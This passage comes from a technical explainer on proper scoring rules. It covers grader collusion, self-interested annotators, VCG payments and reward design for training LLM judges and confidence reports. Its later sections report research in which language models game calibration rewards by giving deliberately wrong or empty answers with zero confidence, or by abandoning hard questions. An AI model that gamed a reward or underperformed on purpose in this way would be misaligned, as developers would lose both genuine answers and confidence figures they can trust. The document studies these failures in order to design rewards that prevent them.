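The same averaging lets a group of graders take money from the organiser when each grader is scored separately, as is usual. In Neyman and Roughgarden's example, three forecasters believe the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. The table shows their total Brier score if they report honestly and if they all report 60%.

| Outcome | Honest reports | All report 60% | Gain |
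|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.64 + 0.75 + 0.99 = 2.38 | 3 × 0.84 = 2.52 | 0.14 |
| No rain | 0.84 + 0.75 + 0.19 = 1.78 | 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 | 0.14 |

The total rises by the same amount whatever the weather. Economists call such a riskless profit arbitrage. Any shared report from 0.546 to 0.637 raises the forecasters' total in both cases, so they don't have to find the exact average.

When graders score one another, the main danger is that they agree on a label without reading. That would gain them little here, because the organiser knows the right label. The more these colluders' honest beliefs differ, the more they gain by all reporting the average. Under the Brier score, their combined gain is the sum of the squared distances between each belief and the average, which here is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.14.

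Strict propriety still holds for each forecaster alone. The one who believes 90% expects to score 0.91 by reporting honestly and 0.82 by reporting 60%, and the other two also expect their own scores to fall. All three take part only if they can share the money. They can agree, for example, that each will receive what an honest report would have earned, plus a third of the extra 0.14. To do this, they must be able to communicate beforehand and settle up afterwards.

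Neyman and Roughgarden credit Chun and Shachter with proving that every strictly proper rule allows arbitrage whenever the members of a group disagree. For yes-or-no labels, the tangents from earlier show why. The payments for each report are the heights of a tangent to the convex curve G, so the group's average payments are the heights of the average of their tangents, which is also a straight line. No tangent rises above the curve, and each touches it only at its own report, so when reports differ, the average line lies strictly below the curve everywhere. If this line is moved straight up until it touches the curve, it becomes the tangent at some report r. If everyone reports r instead, the group's average payment rises by the distance the line moved, whichever label occurs.

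The shared report r is the point where the slope of G equals the average slope at the original reports. For the Brier score, r is the ordinary average of those reports. For the logarithmic rule, the slope is the logarithm of the odds, so the forecasters in the example would all report about 0.645 and gain 0.40 in total. Replacing the Brier score with another strictly proper rule therefore changes the report the colluders choose but doesn't stop them from colluding. The binarised rule doesn't stop them either, since colluding raises their expected number of prizes by 0.14.

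The organiser loses information as well as money. From three identical reports, the organiser can't tell that the graders disagreed, which might have been a reason to ask a fourth, or which grader was most accurate. Because many different shared reports are profitable, the organiser can't even be sure of recovering the average belief.

### Contracts that remove the gain

Paying each of two graders their own score minus the other's stops them from profiting as a pair, because their payments always add up to zero. Each grader still does best by being honest. With three or more graders, keeping the total at zero stops the whole group from profiting, but two can still collude at the expense of a third.

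Neyman and Roughgarden found contracts that prevent arbitrage by groups of any size. With m graders, each receives:

S(own report) − (m − 1)²·S(average of the others' reports) + α·(average probability the others gave to the label that occurred)

For yes-or-no labels, S is the quadratic score in the form 1 − 2(q − y)². The constant α can be any negative number or any positive number that is at least 4(m − 1)². Only the first term depends on the grader's own report, so the contract is strictly proper.

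The second term is weighted so that, when outsiders' reports stay fixed, a group's total pay depends only on the average of its members' reports. The three forecasters would gain nothing by all moving to 60%, because their average is already 60%. The third term deals with changes to the average. If α is negative, the group's total pay falls when it raises its average and the answer is correct, or lowers its average and the answer is incorrect. No coordinated change can then increase the group's pay under both outcomes.

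The weight on other people's accuracy grows quickly with the number of graders, which brings back the problem of risk. With ten graders, (m − 1)² is 81. If α is close to zero and the other nine reports average 0.7, the second term differs by about 65 points between a correct and an incorrect answer. The grader's own honest score differs by only 0.8 points if their belief is also 0.7. Scaling the payments down so that the total swing is $10 leaves a penalty of about 0.3 cents for reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7. Graders' pay would vary widely for reasons they can't control, and they would have almost no reason to be precise.

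The contracts also rule out only riskless profits. Neyman and Roughgarden show that if all the graders believe the answer has a one-half chance of being correct, they can raise their expected pay by all reporting 1. With three graders, each expects to gain 1.5 points, because the contract lowers each grader's pay when the others are accurate, and they can all be inaccurate together. The group still loses if the answer is correct. Either way, the organiser receives three reports of certainty from graders who were completely unsure. Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether any strictly proper scheme could prevent such gains in expectation.

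*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) addresses this with two randomised schemes. In the first, the organiser collects the reports, then pairs the graders at random and pays each their own quadratic score minus their partner's. In the second, the organiser arranges the graders randomly in a ring and pays each their own score minus that of the grader before them. Under both schemes, each grader individually does best by reporting honestly, and the payments are far smaller than under the earlier contracts.

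Edwards claims that no group can raise its expected pay under either scheme. This is true of two graders who face each other, and of the whole pool, whose payments always cancel out, but not of a smaller group inside a larger pool. Suppose the three forecasters are among six, and the organiser pays differences in Brier scores. Each of the three has a three-in-five chance of facing an outsider, in which case a higher score raises their pay without lowering another member's. If all three report 60%, their expected total rises by three-fifths of 0.14, or 0.084, whether it rains or not. In a pool of 100, it rises by 0.137, so random pairing removes almost none of the profit, and the ring gives the same figures.

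Random pairing does better when nearly everyone is colluding. If the whole pool agrees to report 0.7 on every item, all the payments are zero and no one has to read the answers. But a grader who secretly reads them can expect to outscore the others, so the agreement lasts only if the group can punish defectors.

An organiser may get more protection from how they assign the work. The averaging trick requires several graders to report on the same item, so assigning each item to only one grader prevents it. If the organiser wants second opinions, they can choose the overlapping items at random and hide from graders who shares them. Colluders in a large pool would then have to compare whole batches to find the few items they share, and would gain a few cents on each.

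## Graders who have a stake in what the label decides

So far we have assumed that graders gain from a report only through the score, but many also care how their label is used. A developer may grade answers from their own team's model, and an annotator may want future models to share their views. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain looks likely. The local weather forecaster is related to the owner of the indoor venue, and an ordinary proper score does not stop the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain to bring the owner business.

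### How far the report shifts

Suppose the organiser pays k times the Brier score, and the grader also gains b per unit of reported probability, perhaps through a bonus tied to a model's average grade. A grader with belief p who reports q gains b(q − p) from the bonus and loses k(q − p)² in expected score. The difference is largest when b = 2k(q − p), so the best report is:

q = p + b/(2k)

If b is 10 cents and k is 50 cents, the report shifts by 0.10. A grader whose belief is 0.7 reports 0.8, which gains 1 cent and costs half a cent. Every grader whose belief is 0.9 or more reports 1, so the organiser can't recover those beliefs even by knowing b.

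The benefit grows in proportion to the shift and the penalty grows with its square, so a small enough exaggeration always leaves the grader better off. A larger stake on the score shrinks the shift but never removes it. Reducing the shift to 0.01 takes a stake of $5, and 0.001 takes $50.

For other smooth rules, the shift is roughly b divided by k times the curvature of G. Under the logarithmic rule this gives:

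q ≈ p + b·p(1 − p)/k

With the same b and k, the shift is about 0.04 at a belief of 0.7 and 0.002 at 0.99, so graders who are nearly certain exaggerate much less than under the Brier score. Nobody reports 1 unless they are completely sure.

A benefit that depends on a threshold does more damage. Suppose the organiser approves every answer with a report of at least 0.8, and the grader gains 10 cents from each approval. A grader whose belief p is below 0.8 does best by reporting exactly 0.8 whenever k(0.8 − p)² is less than 10 cents. If k is 50 cents, this happens for beliefs between 0.35 and 0.8. The lower end of that range rises to 0.66 if k is $5, and to about 0.76 if k is $50. Quadrupling k only halves the width of the range.

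### Deducting the grader's interest

If the organiser knows what the grader gains from a decision, they can deduct that amount from the grader's payment. In the threshold example, they would pay the Brier score minus 10 cents for each approval, so the grader's total gain would depend only on the score. Boutilier calls this a compensation rule and proves that every proper payment for such a grader has this form. The organiser has to promise in advance to make the deduction after deciding, but doesn't have to reveal the threshold beforehand.

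The organiser will rarely know the exact amount. Suppose they can estimate what each decision is worth to the grader to within 1 cent, and deduct that estimate. For the Brier score with a 50-cent stake, Boutilier's bound then allows misreports of up to 0.2. The grader gains from a misreport only if it changes the decision, so the risk is greatest near the threshold. An organiser who has chosen the threshold well is almost indifferent between approving and rejecting there, so a changed decision does little harm.

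Graders with a large stake may also decline to report. A grader who stands to gain $5 from an approval would owe the organiser money after the deduction. If they expect the organiser to approve the answer anyway, they can keep the $5 by not reporting. The organiser may have to pay such a grader up to the full value of their stake to take part, so Boutilier recommends choosing experts who have little at stake or who want the same decisions as the organiser.

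Larger stakes also fail if the grader can influence the reference label. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) gives an example that works like this on the Brier scale. A grader believes an answer has a 0.5 chance of being correct but reports 0.6, and a reviewer who sees the report becomes 60% likely to accept the answer. The grader's expected score rises from 0.75 to 0.76. The gain is worth half a cent at a 50-cent stake and 50 cents at a $50 stake, so raising the stake makes the manipulation more profitable. The organiser can prevent this by using a reviewer who hasn't seen the report. If the organiser can't afford one for every item, using one for a random share of items reduces the grader's influence in proportion to that share.

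### Checking only the approved answers

A grader with no outside interest still has a stake in the verdict if the verdict decides whether the organiser scores the grader. This happens when the organiser discards rejected answers and sends approved ones to an expert or a customer, who finds out whether they are correct.

Suppose the organiser approves answers with a report of at least 0.5, pays graders a Brier score of one minus the squared error on approved answers, and pays nothing on the rest. A grader with a belief of 0.2 earns nothing by reporting honestly but expects 0.75 by reporting 0.5. If the organiser instead charges graders for their squared error on approved answers, a grader with a belief of 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 by reporting honestly and nothing by reporting 0.4. The first scheme pushes graders to approve everything, and the second pushes them to reject everything they aren't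 sure of. The two scores differ only by a constant, which wouldn't affect graders' incentives if the organiser scored every item.

The organiser can correct the verdicts by paying a flat 0.75 for each rejection, which is what a grader with a belief of exactly 0.5 expects to earn by approving. But reports of 0.05 and 0.45 then earn the same amount, and a grader who rejects every item without reading it also gets 0.75 per item.

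Random checks of rejected answers solve the problem more fully. Suppose the organiser checks every approved answer and 5% of the rejected ones, and divides each score by the probability that the answer would be checked. As with the earlier spot checks, expected pay is the same as if the organiser had checked everything, so honesty is again the best choice. With 400 rejected answers, this takes about 20 extra expert labels. The weighting doesn't cancel a grader's outside interest in approval, so the organiser would still have to deduct its value separately.

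### When the organiser can learn only by acting

Some options can be checked only by adopting them. Suppose an organiser must choose between two customer-service models and will learn only whether the chosen one meets its target. A grader believes model A has a 0.6 chance of success and model B a 0.2 chance. If the organiser adopts the higher-rated model and gives the grader a Brier score for that rating, honest ratings lead to A being adopted and an expected score of 0.76. By rating A at 0.1 and B at 0.2, the grader gets B adopted and raises the expected score to 0.84, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success. The next section discusses a similar incentive that arises when a model chooses the answer it then rates.

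Della Penna credits Othman and Sandholm (2010) with proving that no symmetric scoring rule gives the right incentives when the organiser always adopts the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, as the Brier score does. Adding a 1-point bonus when the adopted model succeeds breaks the symmetry, working like the earlier bonus for a correct rating. An honest grader then expects 1.36 points if A is adopted and 1.04 if B is, so they want the better model to be adopted. They still have no reason to be accurate about B, since any report for B below 0.6 earns the same score.

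The bonus doesn't help in a decision market, where graders take turns revising a shared forecast and each earns the improvement in score over the previous one. Both forecasts receive the bonus, so it cancels out. Suppose the current forecast is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, and the next grader agrees about A but believes B's chance is 0.5. If they report 0.5 for B, the organiser adopts A and they earn nothing. If they report 0.61 for B, the organiser adopts B and they expect to earn about 0.08, even though they think A is better. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that always adopting the best-rated option can fail to reward honesty whatever scoring rule the market uses.

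Chen and co-authors showed that strict propriety requires every option to have some chance of being adopted. In their model, as *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* describes it, the organiser announces in advance how the reported probabilities will determine the chance of choosing each option. For example, the organiser might adopt the higher-rated model 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, then divide the score by the probability of the choice made. Each model contributes its full score on average, so honest reports earn 0.76 + 0.84 = 1.60, and the grader can't gain by changing which model is the favourite. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets*, graders don't need to know the exact probabilities as long as they trust that none is zero.

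The drawback is that the organiser must sometimes adopt the option they expect to do worse. Choosing B once in 20 times lowers the average chance of success from 0.60 to 0.58. Choosing it once in 100 times lowers it only to 0.596, but the organiser must then multiply B's score by 100 whenever they adopt B. If a bad choice could do serious harm, an organiser may be unwilling to make it at random, and graders may not believe a promise to do so. Checking a discarded answer is much safer because nobody has to use it.

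### Annotators who want to steer a model

Developers often train a reward model on annotators' preferences, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes this as a form of implicit voting. An annotator who cares how the language model behaves may therefore vote strategically.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give an example in which annotators divide 100% of their preference between two answers. One annotator gives the first answer 60%, and all the others give it 20%. The developer takes the lowest share that anyone gives each answer and rescales the two shares to total 100%. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets 33%. If the lone annotator instead reports 87%, the first answer gets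 the 60% that annotator wanted, no matter how many others disagree.

This combining rule gives one person unusual power, but a simple average has the same weakness. If four other annotators report 20%, an honest report of 60% produces an average of 28%, and a report of 100% raises it to 36%. In a pool of thousands, each annotator would have much less influence, though an organised group could still shift the average.

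*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that share one model, such as departments in a company. The developer trains the model to maximise the groups' total satisfaction, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If a group values every response but some more than others, it can always gain by understating how much it values its least favourite response.

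The researchers also tested simple misreports with models based on Llama-2 7B. In one test, one simulated group wanted harmless answers and another wanted humorous ones. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how much its preferences differed from the other group's. The developer chose from a fixed set of blended models, so the test shows that the incentive exists but not how often real annotators act on it.

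Scoring the annotators wouldn't solve this, because there is no reference label for what someone privately prefers. A score based on other people's choices would reward annotators for predicting those choices, as in the earlier panel example.

### Charging people for their effect on others

Another approach is to charge each person for the harm their report does to everyone else. The developer finds the outcome that is best for the whole group, then the outcome that would be best for the group without that person. The charge is how much worse off the others are under the first outcome than under the second. Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism.

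Suppose each of the five annotators from the averaging example loses $1 times the squared distance between the result and their own view. The average of their views minimises their total loss. The table shows what happens to the annotator whose true view is 60% as they change their report. The other four would all have been satisfied with 20%, so the charge equals their combined loss.

| Report | Result | Loss from the result | Charge | Total cost |
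|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 16.0 cents | 0 | 16.0 cents |
| 60% | 28% | 10.2 cents | 2.6 cents | 12.8 cents |
| 80% | 32% | 7.8 cents | 5.8 cents | 13.6 cents |
| 100% | 36% | 5.8 cents | 10.2 cents | 16.0 cents |

Without the charge, the annotator would do best to report 100%. With it, the annotator's total cost is the whole group's loss, minus an amount they can't affect. The developer minimises the group's reported loss, so if the annotator reports honestly, the developer minimises exactly what the annotator wants minimised. This holds whatever the others report.

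Park and colleagues prove this result for several ways of measuring the distance between a person's view and the outcome. They assume that the developer knows which measure applies, and that people trade money against that distance at a fixed rate. They acknowledge that developers don't generally charge annotators now, and suggest that a government could charge them through taxes or that AI companies could adjust their pay.

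Sun and colleagues apply the same principle to groups sharing a model, and honest reporting gave the highest net benefit in all their tests. Calculating the charges takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to train an extra model for each group, leaving that group out. Using checkpoints saved from the main run avoids the extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but the developer may end up paying some groups instead of charging them. The method also requires an objective that adds up the groups' satisfaction, so it doesn't cover training designed to protect the worst-off group.

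People may find it easier to choose between two options than to put a number on their preferences. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) estimate each person's costs from such choices and calculate payments from the estimates. The most anyone can gain by misreporting falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. The proof assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring an option depends on how much better it is than the other.

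The researchers simulated an electricity market in which households were paid to adjust their heating and cooling. After 1,000 comparisons per household, none of the four misreports tested gained more than 0.03 units of utility, compared with 0.22 when the organiser paid households their estimated costs. The payments don't have to balance, so the organiser can lose money. The experiment also didn't involve labelling answers for a language model.

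These charges depend on how much a report changes the outcome for other people, not on how well it matches a label, so they are not scoring rules. They don't reward reading carefully or being right. An annotator in the table whose honest judgement is 60%, but who doesn't care how the model turns out, does best by reporting 20% to avoid the charge. Charging paid annotators with no stake in the model would therefore teach them to copy the majority.

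### Steering without payments

A developer can also limit strategic reporting by combining the reports differently. In the five-person example, taking the median would keep the result at 20% whatever the lone annotator reported. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that takes medians of preferences estimated from annotators' labels and is approximately immune to misreporting.

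Wojtowicz and colleagues examine two rules that involve no payments and under which nobody can gain by misreporting, provided each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. In the first, people vote separately on each choice the model will face. Only the direction of their preference counts, so nobody gains by exaggerating its strength, but a slight preference among three people can override a serious objection from two. In the second, the developer picks one participant at random and follows their preferences. This gives everyone a chance of deciding, but the person selected may want something that most of the others dislike.

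## Training AI judges and model confidence with proper scoring rules

Developers can also use a scoring rule as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The developer doesn't have to explain the rule to the model or give it any other incentive to follow it. But training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including behavior the developer didn't mean to reward.

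### How a reward shapes a report

Training with a strictly proper scoring rule works whether or not a language model has beliefs in the human sense. Suppose an AI judge compares pairs of answers, A and B, and can't distinguish 1,000 of its training pairs from one another. If annotators preferred B in 700 of them, reporting a 0.7 probability that B is preferred earns an average Brier score of 0.79, more than any other number would, so training moves the judge's reports towards 0.7. The "belief" in the definition of a strictly proper rule is then how often the label occurs among items the model can't distinguish. Training also maximises the average reward, so risk aversion, which makes people shade their reports, doesn't affect the judge's.

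A single label gives noisy feedback, however. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 for these pairs raises the score by 0.05 when the annotator prefers B and lowers it by 0.15 when the annotator prefers A. The exaggeration therefore improves the score on 70% of pairs, and it takes several hundred pairs to clearly distinguish its average loss of 0.01 per pair from chance.

A common training step can also undo the effect of a proper rule. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm, subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each response's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. Suppose annotators prefer B 70% of the time and the judge's reports are near 0.7. Raising a report by 0.01 adds 0.006 to the Brier score if the annotator prefers B and subtracts 0.014 otherwise, so the two effects balance on average. But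 all the judge's responses to one pair are scored against the same label, so the standard deviation of their rewards also differs between the two cases in the ratio 6 to 14. Dividing by it makes the two effects equal in size. Training then pushes the report up more often than down, until it reaches 1, as under the linear score.

Skill scores have the same fault because they also multiply a proper score by a number that depends on the label. The training runs in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and in Tan, Lin and colleagues' *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026) leave out the division.

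### Teaching a judge to forecast a panel

The AI judges in *Judging with Confidence* forecast the share of a simulated panel that prefers answer B to answer A. As in the earlier comparison of annotation budgets, Li and colleagues trained some judges by imitation on ten votes per pair and others by reinforcement learning on one vote per pair. The panel had seven characters, such as a safety advocate and a reader who likes short answers. An "everyday user" had four times the weight of any other character, so it cast about 40% of the votes.

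A ten-vote share is an imprecise target. If 70% of the panel prefers B, the share in a sample of ten is typically off by about 14 percentage points. Imitation also trains the judge to reproduce a number as text, so if the target is 0.7, it doesn't directly reward a report of 0.6 more than a report of 0.1.

In the reinforcement learning runs, the judge wrote its reasoning and a probability, and a program scored the probability against the single vote. One version used the Brier score and another the logarithmic score, with probabilities limited to between 0.001 and 0.999.

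When the program couldn't find a number in a response, Li and colleagues gave the response the worst possible score, which is 0 under the Brier rule. An honest report averages at least 0.75, so it always has a higher expected score than an unreadable response. If they had used minus the squared error as the reward and kept 0 for unreadable responses, the judge would have scored best by never writing a readable number.

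The table shows results for two models on 1,000 test pairs, each with ten votes from the same simulated panel. The last two columns show how often a judge gave the same verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

| Method | Squared error, Gemma-2-9B | Squared error, Qwen-2.5-7B | Same verdict after swap, Gemma | Same verdict after swap, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, reasons first | 0.107 | 0.157 | 81% | 64% |
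| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 | 80% | 65% |
| Imitation of ten-vote shares | 0.097 | 0.114 | 84% | 83% |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 | 88% | 87% |
| Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 | 89% | 90% |

The Brier reward gave the lowest error for both models. Li and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic rule did worse because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable. Even a perfect judge would have an error of about 0.02 on evenly or nearly evenly split pairs, because ten votes are too few to measure the panel's preference exactly.

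An additional run helps explain why single votes beat ten-vote shares. The researchers trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs they had used for imitation, with ten votes each. It did better than the untrained model but worse than when trained on single votes for 50,000 pairs. Seeing more pairs therefore seems to help, apart from the change of training method.

Gemma's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was slightly worse with the Brier reward (0.088) than with temperature scaling (0.083). But this measure is a poor test of the method because it defines accuracy as agreement with the panel's majority verdict. A judge that correctly reports 0.7 when the panel splits 70–30 will match the majority every time, so it will look underconfident by 0.3.

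The scoring rule was probably not the only reason order bias fell. The researchers showed the judges each training pair in both orders, with the label reversed, so a judge could not improve its score by favouring whichever answer came second. The imitation runs did the same and also reduced the bias for both models.

Because the training votes came from a simulated panel, Li and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 items, each labelled by three people. Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4 in earlier work. This is some evidence that the training carries over to human preferences, though it tests only the judges' verdicts, not whether their probabilities match how people's votes split.

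### Correcting a judge afterwards

Temperature scaling adjusts a judge's probabilities without changing the judge itself. For a choice between two answers, it divides the logarithm of the judge's odds by a single number, fitted on a set of labelled items. If that number is 2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.6 becomes 0.55. No probability crosses one half, so the verdicts stay the same.

For Gemma, temperature scaling reduced squared error by about three-quarters as much as the Brier reward did. The judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the panel's majority 87% of the time, compared with 81% after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling may therefore be enough for an organiser who is happy with a judge's verdicts, but there is a stronger reason to train a judge that often picks the wrong answer.

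Corrections can also combine many weak judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Yanran Li, 2026) compares keeping only the most accurate judges on a panel with keeping all of them. Each judge's vote is weighted by its record on labelled items. If a judge was right on 70 of 100 items, its vote for B adds about 0.83 to the logarithm of the odds that B is better. If it was right on only 30, its vote for B subtracts about 0.83. A further correction then adjusts the combined probability, because the weights treat the judges' mistakes as independent, while related models often make the same ones.

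The study used four benchmarks with 38 to 174 judges. It repeatedly split each benchmark in half, fitting the weights and correction on one half and testing on the other. The table gives the average logarithmic penalty after correction, where lower is better.

| Benchmark | Judges on the panel | Five most accurate judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
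| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Before the final correction, dropping weak judges sometimes gave better probabilities. After it, the full panel did better than the top three and top five judges in every comparison, but it did not beat the top ten on LLMBar. The penalties are surprisingly small, given that JudgeBench consists of questions that individual judges often get wrong. A penalty of 0.016 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 98%, so it would be worth repeating the test on other data before relying on the result.

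In theory, adding a judge can't make the best possible correction worse, for the same reason that reading an item can't lower an honest grader's expected score. In practice, the organiser has to estimate the reliability of 38 judges from only 175 labelled pairs (half of JudgeBench).

Some organisers only need to know which verdicts to send to a person. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) train a small network to help with this. They run the judge several times with different example judgements in its prompt, and the network turns the resulting probabilities into a confidence score. They train it to rank items where the judge agreed with people above items where it didn't. This objective is not a proper scoring rule, because it depends only on the order and spacing of the scores, so a confidence of 0.9 needn't mean that the judge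 is right 90% of the time. The organiser uses labelled items to find a cutoff above which the judge agrees with people often enough. The scores are suitable for deciding whether to accept a verdict or refer it, but they can't be used as probabilities in other calculations.

### Models that rate their own answers

A judge comparing two given answers reports on something it can't change. A model that answers a question and then states its confidence controls both. The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* combines the two. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and c for the stated confidence, the reward is:

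y − (c − y)²

At full confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. A wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table compares the result with training for correctness alone. It also includes a separate classifier that estimates whether the first model's answers are correct.

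| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets the error was still 0.21, which is large for anyone relying on the stated confidence. Prompting alone did much less. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

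On mathematics, the Brier term cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and the classifier also reached 0.10. But the classifier was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It gave a random correct answer higher confidence than a random incorrect one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the model with the Brier term.

The correctness-only model stated 85–100% confidence in nearly all its answers. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, one of the six other datasets, because all the models were right about 90% of the time there.

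### Why a deliberate mistake can pay

Suppose the developer rewards only calibration, using a Brier score. A model whose best answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct expects a score of 0.79 if it gives that answer and states 0.7. It can score a perfect 1 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. This is the same loophole as choosing an unlikely rating and reporting low confidence in it.

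*Beyond Binary Rewards* tests this reward on a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. When the reward was applied only to the part of the response that dealt with confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08.

As with ratings, a reward for correctness can also close the loophole, but only if it is large enough. Suppose the model's answer has a probability c of being correct and it reports c honestly. With one Brier term, it expects:

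c − c(1 − c)² − (1 − c)c² = c − c(1 − c) = c²

This is never negative and rises with c, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. With two Brier terms, it expects:

c − 2c(1 − c) = c(2c − 1)

This is negative whenever c is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever its best answer is more likely wrong than right.

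The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under four schemes. A deliberate mistake with zero confidence earns 0 under all four schemes. The pure Brier reward here is minus the squared error.

| Chance that the best answer is correct | Pure Brier | Correctness plus one Brier term | Correctness plus two Brier terms | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
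| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe in general. They write f(c) for the reward for a correct answer with confidence c, and g(c) for the reward for an incorrect one. A reward is "non-hackable" in their terms if it has three properties:

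- f rises with confidence and g falls.
- The honest confidence has the highest expected reward.
- The expected reward for an honest report rises with the chance of being correct.

An ordinary proper scoring rule can lack the third property. They prove that a smooth reward has all three, with ties allowed, exactly when:

f′(c) = (1 − c)·w(c) and g′(c) = −c·w(c), for some w(c) that is never negative

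f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0

The first line is the ticket formula from earlier, with w(c) as the number of tickets on sale around price c. The second line closes the loophole. The honest expected reward has slope f(c) − g(c), so it rises with c as long as a correct answer earns more than an incorrect one stated with the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls, the gap between them is smallest near c = 0, and the developer only has to check it there.

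With one Brier term, f and g both start at 0, so the reward just passes. With two, f starts at −1 and g at 0, so it fails. With the logarithmic score, f starts at minus infinity, and no fixed bonus for correctness can offset that. The developer can fix this by limiting the confidences a model may state. If the lowest is 1/203, or about 0.5%, a logarithmic term is safe if its weight is at most about 0.19.

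Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen 2.5 3B on a similar version of HotpotQA, where questions are harder when the missing passages contain the answer. The table shows how often the trained model answered correctly.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus one Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus two Brier terms | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
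| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Pure Brier | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second Brier term cut accuracy by more than half on hard questions but by only about a sixth on easy ones, which fits the prediction that the model would give up where it was likely to be wrong. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might prefer that to a bad guess, so whether it counts as cheating depends on what the developer wants. A developer who wants the model's best attempt and an honest confidence won't get both from this reward.

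An unsafe reward doesn't always cause the problem. With two Brier terms in the reward, accuracy on the hard questions in one mathematics dataset was 31.9%, close to the 32.3% from rewarding correctness alone. On another mathematics dataset, accuracy fell to almost zero at every difficulty level. Results with the logarithmic score are just as uneven. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a larger Qwen model trained with that score reached 59.5% on HotpotQA without giving up, but stopped answering altogether in a simple guessing game. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model happens to try, so one training run without the problem doesn't show that the reward is safe.

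A safe reward also doesn't guarantee good training. On the second mathematics dataset, a model trained with one reward that has all three of Tan and colleagues' properties scored only 33% on easy questions, compared with 53% for a model rewarded for correctness alone. The properties remove the incentive to answer badly, but some rewards that have them may still make learning harder.

An AI judge that reports the probability that B is better can't use this loophole, because its report doesn't change which answer the annotator preferred. Asking for a verdict and a confidence is also safe if there are only two verdicts, because "A, with 30% confidence" then means the same as "B, with 70% confidence" and gets the same Brier score. But if the judge can also answer "tie", and ties are rare, it can improve its score by always answering "tie" with low confidence. The developer then needs to add the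 reward for a correct verdict or ask for the probability of each outcome.

### Marking benchmarks so that guessing doesn't pay

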